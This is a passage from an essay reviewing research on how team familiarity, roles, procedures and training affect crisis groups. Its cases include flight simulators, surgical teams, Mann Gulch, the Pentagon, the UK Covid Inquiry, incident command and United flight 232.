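Any benefit pilots get from time together probably doesn't come from friendship. Kellogg Insight's *a key ingredient for making teams soar* describes research by Sally Blount and her colleagues on dozens of two-person crews in flight simulators. Neither how much the pilots liked each other nor how upbeat their interactions were significantly predicted experts' ratings of their performance. For a leader who wants a crisis group to benefit from familiarity, having people rehearse the work together would be more useful than arranging a dinner.

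### Operating theatres and software projects

Researchers can measure familiarity more precisely in organisations that record who worked on what. In *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together* (2005), Ray Reagans, Linda Argote and Daria Brooks used such records to study joint replacements at a teaching hospital. Surgical teams whose members had worked together more finished the operation faster, after accounting for individual experience and the number of these operations the hospital had done.

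A team's speed is easy to measure but doesn't show how well it catches errors. A team that knows its work may be fast because it has fewer problems, or because it does fewer checks. Death rates are a better measure of what patients care about. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied cardiac surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. When a surgeon did more operations at one hospital, his patients' death rate fell there but did not fall significantly at his other hospitals.

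The surgeon had the same skill and training everywhere, so part of his performance must have depended on something at the hospital. His familiarity with the nurses, anaesthetists and assistants is an obvious candidate. But he also knew that hospital's equipment and routines better, and the study could not fully separate the two effects.

*Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton, 2009) studied software teams using the records of Wipro, a large Indian company. It measured a team's familiarity as the number of projects each pair of members had worked on together, averaged over all pairs. If Asha and Ben have shared four projects, and Chitra has shared one with each of them, the team's familiarity is (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. More familiar teams performed better, but members' years at the company had no consistent relation to performance.

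Huckman and Staats later reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that when familiarity was 50 percent higher, teams produced 19 percent fewer defects and deviated 30 percent less from their budgets. These are large differences, and a company can achieve them just by changing who works with whom.

These figures don't apply directly to ad hoc crisis groups. A 50 percent increase in familiarity is meaningless for strangers, who start from zero. An average also hides how familiarity is distributed. A task force made up of two close-knit departments could score high even if nobody had worked with anyone from the other department. This matters because the errors a crisis group most needs to catch may fall between departments, where each assumes the other has checked something.

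Good performance can also produce familiarity, because managers tend to keep successful teams together and break up those that fail. Researchers can adjust for the difficulty of a project and the experience of its members, but not for everything a manager knows when choosing a team. The laboratory experiments on radio assembly do not have this problem, and they also link familiarity to better performance. Familiarity therefore probably does improve this kind of work, though the size of the improvement is less certain.

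### Groups that stay together for years

Ralph Katz (1982) found evidence in *The Effects of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Performance* that familiarity does not always help a group, so the best crisis group may not be one that never changes its members. He studied 50 research and development groups at a large American company and compared how long each group's members had worked together, on average, with ratings of the group's technical performance.

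Groups performed better the longer they had been together, up to roughly two to four years, but those together for more than five years did markedly worse. These long-standing groups also communicated less among themselves, with the rest of the company and with others in their profession. Katz argued that this isolation explained much of the decline. Engineers who have worked together for years may think they already know what their colleagues would say, and that outsiders have little to teach them.

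Katz compared different groups at about the same time instead of following the same groups as they aged. The long-lived groups may have been working on older technology, or may have lost their most ambitious members to newer projects. Still, his explanation is plausible. If it is right, a group that no longer talks to outsiders can be very good at catching slips in its usual work but fail to notice that the work itself is out of date.

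*Team familiarity—Boon for routines, bane for innovation?* (2022), a review by Birgit Muskat and colleagues, considers this contrast across a wider range of studies. Familiarity helps most clearly when people coordinate on tasks they know, while its value for new ideas is more doubtful. The decline Katz found is a danger for a permanent crisis committee, the obvious alternative to an ad hoc group, unless its members keep up their outside contacts or some of them are replaced from time to time. Ad hoc crisis groups avoid this danger because they last far less than five years.

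### Errors without an agreed standard

Pilots, surgeons and programmers do broadly the same work again and again, so colleagues can learn each other's habits. They also usually agree on what counts as an error, such as an aircraft flying below the minimum height or a program failing a test, so researchers can count the errors.

Strategic decisions in a crisis have few of these features. When the CIA told Kennedy's advisers that a landing in Cuba would succeed, no instrument showed that the estimate was wrong. The advisers had also never planned an invasion together, so even close colleagues would have had no shared routine to apply. The evidence from aviation applies best to crisis errors that resemble those in a cockpit, such as the belief that the exiles could retreat to the mountains.

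It is less useful for errors of judgement, which seem to be harder to challenge even among professionals, judging by the accidents the NTSB investigated. A first officer who doubts a captain's decision to continue an approach can at least point to a written procedure, while an adviser who doubts a president's decision to invade has only his own judgement and may not learn for years whether he was right.

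Nobody has measured how familiarity affects such decisions, as Huckman and his colleagues did for software teams. For each of the thirty-nine decisions that Schafer and Crichlow coded, a historian could count the months each pair of advisers had worked together and compare the average with the number of faults in the process. But advisers become familiar with each other as they gain experience in the job, and thirty-nine cases are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

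Familiarity could help or hurt a group's decisions. An adviser who knows the Joint Chiefs well may read their polite warnings correctly, but he is also more likely to share their assumptions about the enemy. If he does, he has no reason to ask whether a warning is strong enough.

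## Leadership, planning and links to the permanent organisation

Advisers who cannot judge an estimate themselves can still ask someone who can, if they know whom to ask and that person is willing to help. A crisis group depends on the permanent organisation around it for facts, staff and people to carry out its decisions. Shapiro and Cummings examined this dependence at the Pentagon in 1976. They concluded that the Department of Defense handled crises through ad hoc groups and that such groups decide worse than permanent organisations.

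### Who handled a crisis at the Pentagon

The Joint Chiefs of Staff managed crises from the National Military Command Center, where officers kept watch around the clock. Who took charge depended on how serious the crisis was.

| Level | Example | Who handled it | Had they worked together before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Day-to-day trouble | The centre's regular operations team | Yes |
| Limited | Turkey's invasion of Cyprus | A Crisis Action Team | Probably not |
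| Major | The threat that Soviet paratroopers would land in the Middle East in 1973 | An Operation Planners Group of senior officials | Not necessarily |

A standing document set out how to call up a Crisis Action Team and which offices in the Joint Staff, the armed services and the intelligence agencies would supply its members. Shapiro and Cummings still thought the members probably did not know one another, because the Joint Staff was large and its officers moved on often. The document gave members only a general idea of what they had to decide and no standard procedure for deciding it.

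Under this system, people who worked together every day handled minor crises, while more serious ones went to people who might never have met. If a crisis escalated, the Operation Planners Group replaced the Crisis Action Team, perhaps just as the team's members were getting used to each other.

In the mid-1960s, the Pentagon tried to prepare for particular crises. Desk officers had to report any trouble spot that might erupt within a month or two. Most never erupted, and the officers gradually stopped filing reports after about six months. A committee from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA wrote contingency plans, looking about a year ahead. One analyst told Shapiro and Cummings that nobody took the committee's plan for the Dominican Republic out of the safe.

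Shapiro and Cummings concluded that a plan for a specific crisis is usually either too general to use or too specific to fit what happens. They wanted officials to plan who calls whom, where information comes from and who does which job instead, but nobody at the Pentagon specialised in planning this process.

### The case against ad hoc groups

Shapiro and Cummings list seven problems:

- Members can do little planning before the crisis, because the group does not exist yet.
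- They may not make full use of the organisation's staff and information.
- Their arrival makes relations between departments more difficult.
- Stress impairs their decisions more than it impairs those of a permanent organisation.
- The leader and the members have no past work together to build on.
- Conflict is more likely to disrupt the group.
- Members do not become as attached to the group, which Shapiro and Cummings thought usually helps performance.

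Shapiro and Cummings also saw five advantages in ad hoc groups. A group without traditions can adapt faster to a novel situation, and it can take on unusual jobs so that other units can concentrate on what they know. Its members are unlikely to become harmfully close, and a few senior people are less likely to dominate the discussion. Some studies also suggested that ad hoc groups are better at judging how much risk to take. Shapiro and Cummings thought the problems far outweighed these advantages, but they did not explain how they had weighed them.

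They searched the literature and took briefings from about ten officers, analysts and academics. They never compared how an ad hoc team and a permanent team at the Pentagon had handled similar crises. Published case studies helped them little, because most dealt with presidents choosing a policy and few with the staff work behind it. They therefore relied heavily on studies of laboratory groups and on research into earthquakes and other disasters. Shapiro was also checking his own idea, since he had reached much the same conclusion in his review with Gilbert a year earlier.

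Shapiro and Cummings's evidence on stress shows why ad hoc groups and permanent organisations need to be compared on the same task. The disaster researcher Russell Dynes had found that organisations that kept their usual structure and tasks during a disaster, such as a fire department putting out fires after an earthquake, were under surprisingly little stress and performed well. But leaders usually form an ad hoc group because no existing organisation normally does the job. If they gave the same unfamiliar job to a permanent organisation, its members might feel just as much stress. Shapiro and Cummings say that permanent organisations do better "other factors being equal", but much of their evidence doesn't meet that condition.

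The point about cohesiveness also looks weaker now, because Mullen and his colleagues later found no such benefit overall. Shapiro and Cummings are more persuasive on how a group deals with people outside it, a subject most experiments leave out.

### How the links to the organisation fail

In July 1967, during a riot in Detroit, a group of clergymen formed to hand out food, clothing and other aid. Shapiro and Cummings, drawing on research by Thomas Forrest, report that hours passed before the group could act. Its members had never expected to take part in such a crisis, had discussed no plans and did not agree on the group's purpose. The group later organised and worked effectively.

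Some of the time may have been lost simply because news of the riot spread slowly. Forrest (1969), in *The Development of the Interfaith Emergency Center*, a working paper on what was probably the same group, explains that most people in Detroit did not know about the riot at first because officials had got the local news media to play it down. One minister found out only when he telephoned a colleague to ask about trouble in another city, Grand Rapids. A permanent relief organisation might also have started late, though its staff would have known what they were there to do.

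Shapiro and Cummings contrast the clergymen with the Japanese authorities who responded to the 1964 Niigata earthquake. The authorities' plans specified which supplies to use, where to find them and which organisations would distribute them. This comparison favours planning, but it is between a government and a handful of volunteers with less money and fewer staff. Dynes and his colleagues, who studied Niigata, warned that written plans are not enough, and that people have to know them and preferably rehearse them.

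Another of Shapiro and Cummings's examples fits less well with their view that officials would ignore plans for a specific crisis. Before the Jordan crisis of 1970, the Washington Special Actions Group had prepared scenarios and detailed plans for that crisis, covering every contingency the group could reasonably foresee, and one study credits this preparation with much of the success that followed. Perhaps such plans are useful when the people who write them also manage the crisis, as members of a standing group can expect to do.

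A new group may also fail to use resources its parent organisation already has. G. A. Kreps studied police departments in fifteen cities that expected to take part in crises and exchanged information with similar organisations. They had worked out what training and equipment they needed, developed many ways to use their resources, and involved more of their own units. Someone who joins a crisis group on the day may not know that another department has the map or expert the group needs. Kennedy made it harder for his advisers to know what was available when he dismantled Eisenhower's advisory system.

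Even if the members know whom to ask, they may not get an answer. Disaster researchers found that in some communities an ad hoc civil defence group was supposed to coordinate the emergency response, but the police and other permanent organisations tended to avoid its authority and were reluctant to share the information they had gathered. People who made decisions day to day often regarded such groups as outsiders or even as incompetent.

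These two reactions can reinforce each other. If the police keep their reports to themselves, the group will give orders that don't fit the situation, and the police will feel they were right not to trust it. Better discussion within the group would not solve this, because the person with the missing fact is in another building and has decided not to share it.

Shapiro and Cummings conclude that organisations coordinate better in a crisis if they have dealt with one another before. They advise that the leader of an ad hoc group should at least have already worked with its key members. In the community disasters they reviewed, the leaders of successful ad hoc groups had done so. If the leader is weak, the members may try to replace him, share the job with him informally or do without a leader. Any of these disrupts the group, especially if someone higher up appointed him and nobody can openly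 take his place.

### An order nobody followed

In a fast emergency, people have no time to get to know their leader. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Karl Weick (1993) relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* to analyse the deaths of 13 firefighters at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949.

Most of the dead were smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires. The Forest Service put crews together from a common pool, and the men in this one had not worked together as a crew before. Weick describes them as "relative strangers" who did not know their foreman, Wagner Dodge. William Hellman was second in command.

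Fifteen men jumped on the afternoon of 5 August and joined a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. Their radio smashed when its parachute failed to open. The spotters on the aircraft had expected the crew to control the fire by ten the next morning, and the men kept believing this. One of them took photographs, and Dodge and the ranger stopped for a meal, which made the fire seem less serious to the rest.

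Dodge had sent Hellman ahead to lead the crew along the other side of the gulch towards the river. He returned to the front of the line at 5:40 and saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was about 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round and led them up a steep slope through tall grass. Flames 30 feet high were soon advancing at 610 feet (about 200 yards) a minute.

Dodge told the men to drop their tools. He then lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, because the main fire would have no fuel there. The men all ran for the ridge instead. A watch on one of the dead had stopped at 5:56. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a gap in the rocks at the top.

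Weick argues that the crew's role structure, a set of positions with known duties, was all that held it together. The foreman normally chose the route and gave orders, while his deputy walked at the back, repeated the orders and checked that everyone understood them. When Dodge put Hellman in front, nobody did the deputy's job, Hellman had to find a route, which he was not used to doing, and the line spread out. The order to drop tools then weakened the group further, because men without tools no longer felt like a fire crew with a foreman. By the time Dodge told them to lie down, they thought he had gone mad. In Weick's view, the men panicked because the group had fallen apart.

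This looks like the opposite of the Bay of Pigs, where advisers went along with a plan that several of them doubted. Under newgroup syndrome, we would expect near-strangers to follow their leader. One explanation is that Kennedy's advisers faced no immediate danger by keeping quiet, whereas Dodge's men would have had to lie down in front of a fire on the word of someone they hardly knew. People who lack shared experience may be afraid to contradict a leader and unwilling to take a large risk for him. A leader who hears no objections in a meeting should therefore not assume that members will carry out a dangerous decision.

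Weick's interpretation is open to doubt for several reasons. Maclean began serious work on the disaster almost 28 years after it happened, when Dodge was long dead and Sallee and Rumsey were the only living witnesses of the fire. He took them back to the gulch in 1978 and found that they remembered the time before they reached safety less accurately than what followed. A member of the Forest Service's inquiry had also persuaded them in 1951 to change their testimony about the timing. The men who died could not explain why they ran, so Weick can only guess that they had stopped thinking of themselves as a crew.

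The men also had simpler reasons not to obey. The fire was deafening, smoke hid much of the slope, and some of them may not have understood what Dodge wanted. Smokejumpers learned the escape fire as a standard tactic only after Mann Gulch. Men who had worked under Dodge for ten years might well have run too, and running was not hopeless, since two of those who ran, Sallee and Rumsey, survived unburned. Weick thinks staying together helped them, but they may just have been faster or luckier.

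To judge how much familiarity matters, one would need to know how crews of old colleagues act in the same position. In one discouraging example, the 19 firefighters who died at Yarnell Hill in Arizona in 2013 belonged to a standing crew that trained and worked together. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, note that researchers since Weick have concentrated on what comes after "enactment", meaning the actions by which people help create the situation they then have to understand. At Mann Gulch, the men had few ways out by the time Dodge gave his last order, and better teamwork at that moment could not have undone the march towards the river.

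The Mann Gulch crew's mistake about the fire also started outside the crew. *A "worldview" of disaster*, a study of the 1994 South Canyon fire in Colorado, argues that an organisation's general outlook influences how its people interpret events and make decisions. The men at Mann Gulch had taken off expecting a routine fire, as their organisation did, and after their radio broke, nobody elsewhere could correct them.

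### Britain's improvised groups in 2020

A crisis that lasts for months gives people time to get to know each other, but it can still expose poor links between a new group and the rest of government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) examined how the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made decisions during the pandemic.

The UK government has a forum called COBR, where ministers, officials and experts coordinate the response to emergencies such as terrorist attacks and natural disasters. By early March 2020, senior officials doubted that COBR alone could handle a crisis involving the whole government. They found no established structure to take over, so they had to invent one. On 16 March, on the advice of the head of the civil service, Prime Minister Boris Johnson set up four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for healthcare, public services, the economy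 and international issues.

These groups had the authority of Cabinet committees, and their chairs could take difficult issues to a daily meeting with Johnson at 9:15. The Inquiry found that dividing the work into four areas caused duplication and confused decisions, because the pandemic affected all of them at once. Closing schools, for example, is a decision about public services, but it also keeps nurses at home with their children and other parents away from their jobs. Delegation did not work well either. Johnson said so many decisions were difficult and sensitive that they ended up with him anyway. He later told the Inquiry that people need to know which meetings are for discussion and which are for decisions.

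Most of these ministers knew each other from the Cabinet, so unfamiliarity was probably not their main problem. Even close colleagues will duplicate work if four groups are responsible for parts of the same decision. The groups also cannot be blamed for the deaths described in the Inquiry's gravest finding. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling shows that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the lockdown had started a week earlier, on 16 March, which was the day Johnson set up the groups.

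*Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, a commentary by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, reports that the government wound up the groups by the summer of 2020. Leaders from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had taken part in the groups' meetings, and without those meetings the four governments coordinated less and their rules began to diverge. Separate committees for strategy and operations, supported by a Covid Taskforce of officials, later made decisions more coherent. But the Inquiry criticised the Taskforce for a lack of diverse thinking and for being closed to outside voices, so a more settled structure did not guarantee that ministers heard more views.

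Most of the experts who took part in the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and its subgroups were unpaid and did this work on top of their existing jobs. One subgroup had nobody to search and summarise the research it needed. Frank Atherton, the chief medical officer for Wales, received ad hoc requests by email and telephone, and his office kept no complete list of them. He also lacked the staff to take full notes of early meetings with ministers. In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser worked part-time and had no deputy.

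These advisers were able and willing, but the governments relied on a few of them to do far more than they could. The Inquiry also found that SAGE gave high-quality advice, but that the government made this advice less useful by not stating clear objectives. Scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill under each policy, but they can't say which policy is best until ministers decide what they want to achieve.

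Northern Ireland's experience suggests that rehearsal is not enough, and that a trained reserve is of little use unless particular people have a duty to turn up. Its government had planned and tested emergency arrangements for a no-deal Brexit and had trained more than 800 civil servants. It activated these arrangements on 16 March 2020, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to run the coordination hub, which did not open until 26 March. Detroit's clergymen, who had no plan, had needed only hours to get started.

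The Inquiry's findings depend partly on witnesses who had reputations to protect, and they can't separate the effects of structure from those of personality. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that the Inquiry blamed a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government for making advice and decisions worse, and that Johnson's office and the Cabinet Office struggled to recruit senior leaders as a result. Better committees might have achieved little with the same people in charge. The Institute for Government criticises the Inquiry for telling governments to plan structures for long emergencies without detailing what these should look like. In a March 2026 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister said the government had already made significant changes to its crisis structures, but these have not yet been tested in another pandemic.

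A rough comparison of established and improvised bodies across the four governments does not clearly favour either. In London, the Cabinet often had little part in the decisions, and in Scotland a small group of ministers held authority. The Welsh Cabinet was fully involved and decided mostly by consensus. Yet in autumn 2020, the Scottish government acted quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while the Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not start its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland's Executive was also an established body, but its members split along party lines and imposed four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers had called for six.

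## Roles, procedures and training that stand in for familiarity

Few crisis groups can wait until their members know one another. But people who have just met regularly work well together in hospitals, film studios and fire services, because each person already knows a job that fits with everyone else's.

### Trusting a role before knowing the person

Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, argue that members of temporary groups rely on "swift trust". They have no time to find out whether their colleagues deserve trust, so they judge them by categories such as profession and get on with the work. A surgical patient does much the same when she lets an anaesthetist put her to sleep without checking how good he is. She trusts his position and the hospital that gave it to him.

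Meyerson and colleagues expected trust to form faster when people deal with each other in their roles rather than as individuals. They expected less trust when someone behaves inconsistently or blurs the line between roles. They also expected trust to form faster in a small labour pool, presumably because a bad reputation follows people to their next job. They drew these propositions from earlier literature, not from an experiment.

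*Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* separates swift trust, which exists before people interact, from the trust that grows as they watch each other work. Swift trust is a poor guide to whether a particular person is right. Trusting people because of their roles lets strangers start work quickly, but it can also make them defer too much. Schlesinger's deference to more senior officials before the Bay of Pigs was partly this kind of trust.

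### Film crews and trauma teams

A film crew forms for one production and then breaks up. In *Gaffers, gofers, and grips* (2006), Beth Bechky found that job titles give crews only an outline of each person's role, and that people learn the details on set through enthusiastic thanks, polite reprimands and jokes about each other's jobs. If a supervisor loudly thanks an assistant for keeping a doorway clear, everyone nearby learns whose job that is.

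Bechky also stresses that film workers move from one production to the next and up through the roles. They therefore often know the jobs next to their own, and they have reason to behave well because they may meet again. A minister who joins a crisis group has usually had no such apprenticeship. *Stepping In and Out* (2021), a study of two crews, found that even film crews coordinated partly through informal practices that departed from the formal structure.

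Trauma teams have less time to work out such practices. Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, studied a large American trauma centre where a team assembles around each new patient and usually breaks up within 15 to 60 minutes. The team typically has a senior surgeon, a surgical fellow, several residents (doctors still in training), an anaesthetist, a nurse and a technician. Some members have never worked together, and some residents started only days earlier.

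Klein and colleagues found that the senior doctors repeatedly handed active leadership of the team to a more junior doctor and took it back when the situation changed. For example, a resident might direct a stable patient's treatment until the patient's blood pressure fell and the surgeon stepped in. Nobody had to negotiate each handover, because everyone knew the order of seniority and expected leadership to move along it. The arrangement also let novices learn without leaving them to treat a dying patient alone.

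The researchers interviewed staff and, in their first phase of work alone, spent more than 150 hours watching teams treat about 100 patients. But they looked for what the teams had in common and did not compare teams that delegated well with those that delegated badly. Their claim that this way of leading makes teams more reliable is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also chose one of the best trauma centres in the world, where good staff and equipment might make many kinds of leadership look successful.

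### An emergency department that formed pods

*Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) reports a measured change in performance, which is a rarer kind of evidence. The study took place in an American emergency department that already had clear roles but performed badly. A nurse took a patient's chart from a counter, did her part and put it back. Any free resident then picked it up, and later any free senior doctor. People often did not know who else was treating their patient, so they could not easily ask a question or follow up on a test.

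The hospital divided the department into four areas called pods. Each had a senior doctor, one or two residents, usually three nurses, and its own queue of patients. Staff went to a pod more or less at random for each shift, and within five hours a pod's entire staff could change. The researchers sometimes saw people introduce themselves after an hour of working together. Even so, a nurse who needed a doctor could look round the pod and see whom to ask.

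| | Before the pods | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a patient spent in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Patients per day | 251 | 321 |
| Doctors and nurses per day | 75 | 81 |
| Colleagues each one shared patients with per day | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients who died in the department | 0.11% | 0.09% |

Patients left about three hours sooner even though each staff member had more patients to treat. The fall in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance, and other measures of care did not change significantly. In the statistical analysis, having fewer partners to keep track of accounted for 38 percent of the time saved. Much of the rest may have come from shared responsibility, since everyone in a pod could see its queue growing.

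The hospital also standardised blood tests and discharge paperwork, trained everyone in a trial pod, and added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, so some of the improvement may be due to these changes rather than the pods. The department had been so slow before that almost any sensible reform might have helped. The pods also made staff less willing to help patients in other pods.

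Under the old system, nurses, residents and senior doctors had well-defined duties but still coordinated poorly. Roles seem to work better when people also know who is currently in the group and what result they share responsibility for. A crisis group can establish both at its first meeting by listing its members and writing down its task.

Weak connections between people still have some effect when a team has defined roles. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study in which emergency teams gave less efficient care when their roles were less connected. The loss was smaller if the senior physician could switch easily between styles of thinking, so it still matters who fills the central role.

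### How the Incident Command System works

The Incident Command System is the best-known attempt to give strangers from different organisations a ready-made structure. Fire agencies in California developed it after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from many agencies fought the same fires but used different terms, radios and chains of command. In 2004 the American government made it part of a national standard for all kinds of emergencies.

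Suppose a fire captain and her crew are the first to reach a burning chemical warehouse. The system then works roughly as follows.

1. **Taking command.** The captain announces that she is the incident commander. She sets the first objectives, such as evacuating the building next door. Until she delegates a task, it remains hers.
2. **Adding sections.** As more people arrive, she can appoint chiefs for up to four main sections. Operations fights the fire. Planning collects information, keeps track of crews and drafts the next plan. Logistics finds equipment, food and radios, while finance and administration handles costs and contracts. She can also appoint officers for safety, public information and contact with other agencies.
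3. **Limiting the span of control.** Each supervisor directs about three to seven people or units, with five as the traditional ideal. If 25 crews arrive, the operations chief puts five supervisors in charge of five crews each, so nobody has to follow 25 crews at once.
4. **Keeping one line of orders.** Each person reports to one supervisor. A crew should never receive one order from the police and a conflicting one from the fire service.
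5. **Handing over.** A more qualified commander may take over, but the arrival of someone senior does not change command automatically. The captain first briefs her successor on what has happened, what the plan is and where everyone is working. They then announce when the change takes effect.
6. **Shrinking.** As the fire dies down, the commander releases crews and closes sections. Any remaining duties return to her until she ends the operation.

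If several agencies have legal responsibility, they can form a unified command. Their representatives then agree on one set of objectives and one plan, so the crews still receive consistent orders.

Each added level keeps a supervisor's work manageable but makes information pass through more people. A firefighter who notices an odd smell in the warehouse may have to tell a crew leader, who tells a supervisor, who tells the operations chief. Any of them might leave out the detail that worried the firefighter.

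People who use the chart well are fairly flexible, even though it looks rigid. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large California fire department through interviews and observation for *The Incident Command System* (2001). They found that firefighters added structure as the emergency grew and switched people between roles when needed. Authority over a decision could also move to whoever knew most about it, while formal ranks stayed the same. If an approach failed, crews could withdraw and start again with a new structure.

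Bigley and Roberts also found that firefighters could improvise within limits, as long as the others knew about it, and that commanders worked hard to keep a shared picture of the situation. All this depended on years of common training. Firefighters who may have been strangers at a particular fire had learned the same routines. The study covers one department and does not compare it with one that used another system.

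### Where a common structure is not enough

Disaster researchers have long doubted that a system from the fire service suits every emergency. In 1990, Dennis Wenger, E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes argued that it provided poorly for volunteers and for the many organisations that turn up after a disaster but belong to no command. Detroit's clergymen, for example, would have had no place in its command structure.

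Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre (2006) reached a more mixed verdict in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, which examined how American search and rescue teams used the system in nine disasters. It worked best when its users already belonged to a community, when the demands were routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working emerged. Leaders form ad hoc crisis groups under nearly the opposite conditions.

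Officials also have to know the system before they need it. After Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, federal officials complained that some of their counterparts in Louisiana did not understand the system well enough to use it. When half the group has never seen the organization chart, people can be given titles from it and still not know what to expect from each other.

The structure also helps people much less in choosing an objective than in pursuing one. At the warehouse, almost everyone wants to save lives and put out the fire. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb Cuba, and an operations section could not have settled that disagreement. Ministers who faced the pandemic also had to weigh deaths against closed schools and lost jobs. A government can use incident command for the parts of a crisis where people agree on the aim, but it still needs a way to argue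 about the aim.

### A passenger joins the crew of flight 232

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board when its tail engine broke apart. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces of their DC-10. They had no procedure for losing all three, because the manufacturer had considered it practically impossible. Captain Al Haynes, First Officer William Records and the flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, found that they could steer a little by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines.

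Dennis Fitch, who trained and tested United's DC-10 pilots, was travelling as a passenger. He offered his help through a flight attendant, and Haynes called him forward. Haynes sent him back to the cabin to look at the wings, then had him work the throttles. Haynes and Records told Fitch what the aircraft needed, while Dvorak dealt with United's maintenance staff. Haynes and Fitch exchanged names during the emergency, after Fitch had started helping.

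About 44 minutes after the engine failed, the crew reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing and 112 people died, but 184 survived. Pilots who later faced the same problem in a simulator could not land reliably, and the NTSB said the crew's performance had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

Shared training gave Fitch and the crew a common vocabulary and the same knowledge of the aircraft. It also gave Fitch's job title a precise meaning, so Haynes knew at once roughly what Fitch could do. In the experiment by Phlegar and colleagues described earlier, teams made poor use of a latecomer who held the missing facts. Unlike that latecomer, Fitch joined a crew that knew why he was there and immediately gave him a task that only he was free to do.

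United had also been teaching its captains to use everyone's knowledge. Haynes later said that the four men had 103 years of flying experience between them but no practice at landing an aircraft in this state, so he had no reason to think he knew best. He remained in command while Fitch controlled the engines. Authority over particular decisions shifted in a similar way among the firefighters Bigley and Roberts studied.

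The case is famous because so many people survived, so it cannot show how often a newcomer fits in this well. Haynes gave much of the credit to luck, including daylight and good weather. Cooperation was also easier because everyone wanted to reach a runway and the crew could tell within seconds whether a change of thrust had helped. Fitch was not joining a crew already committed to a plan he thought was wrong.

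### Training people to speak up

Crew resource management, the training that Haynes credited, grew out of accidents in which somebody in the cockpit knew about the problem. In December 1978, another United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain concentrated on a fault in the landing gear. The other crew members knew fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. NASA held a workshop on such failures the following year, and United soon began one of the first training programmes.

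*Human Factors* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes what this training covers. Captains practise telling the crew in advance what each person will do if they have to abort a take-off. Crew members learn to question an order when they have information that suggests it is wrong. Some procedures require pilots to check each other. A pilot who sets a new altitude says it aloud and keeps pointing at the indicator until the other pilot also points and repeats the number.

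The pointing procedure suits pilots who are strangers particularly well. Both pilots do it every time, so it implies no distrust, and the second pilot does not have to decide whether the first has made a mistake or guess how he takes criticism.

Questioning an order is harder than carrying one out. In July 1994, an airliner approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, ran into a sudden change of wind. According to GAO, the captain became disoriented and told the first officer, who was flying, to push the nose down. He did so without question, and 37 people died. Both pilots knew their roles, and the first officer performed his in the narrow sense that he promptly carried out the captain's instruction.

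GAO examined 169 accidents involving major American airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of them, and in nearly a third of those the pilots had not properly followed the principles of crew resource management. GAO did not count the flights on which training in these principles prevented an accident, so the figures cannot show how well the training works. GAO also criticised the aviation regulator for letting some airlines teach the principles in a classroom without having pilots practise them together with flying skills.

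*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of team training for pilots. Pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and often changed their behaviour, but the studies could not establish whether it made flying safer. Fatal accidents are so rare that an airline would need a very large number of flights to detect a difference.

The effect of training on deaths is easier to measure in hospitals than in aviation because hospitals have more deaths. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied surgical teams in the American hospital system for military veterans, which introduced training similar to the pilots' along with checklists and briefings. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18 percent at 74 hospitals that had the programme and by 7 percent at 34 that had not yet started. The hospitals did not join at random, and some may have started early because they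 were already improving. This is still better evidence than pilots' opinions of a course, and it concerns teams whose members change often.

### Learning how to decide in a group

Most of this training is for work with fairly clear standards. In 1970, Hall and Williams tested whether people can also learn to make better group decisions. They compared 30 groups whose members had trained in group dynamics with 30 untrained groups. Half of each kind were ad hoc and half were established. The trained groups made better decisions overall, which suggests that some of what established groups learn together is a general skill that people can take to a new group.

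Such training took days, and the people who signed up for it may have differed from those who did not. The same year, Hall and W. H. Watson published an experiment that tested a quicker remedy. Before giving groups a problem with a known best answer, they briefly instructed some of them to treat disagreement as helpful, not to give in just to avoid conflict, and not to settle differences by voting, averaging or bargaining. These groups did better than groups without the instructions.

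The instructions are meant to counter the habit of compromise that hurt Hall and Williams's earlier ad hoc groups. A crisis leader could read them out in a minute. They would probably help less with a minister who has orders to defend his department's budget, because he would not be compromising out of politeness.

### Exercises and short rehearsals

An exercise can teach people a plan and introduce them to colleagues before a crisis. In 1987, emergency services around Sioux City rehearsed their response to the crash of a large airliner, two years before flight 232 crashed there. Hospitals and rescue crews responded quickly, though partly because an Air National Guard unit happened to be on duty at the airport.

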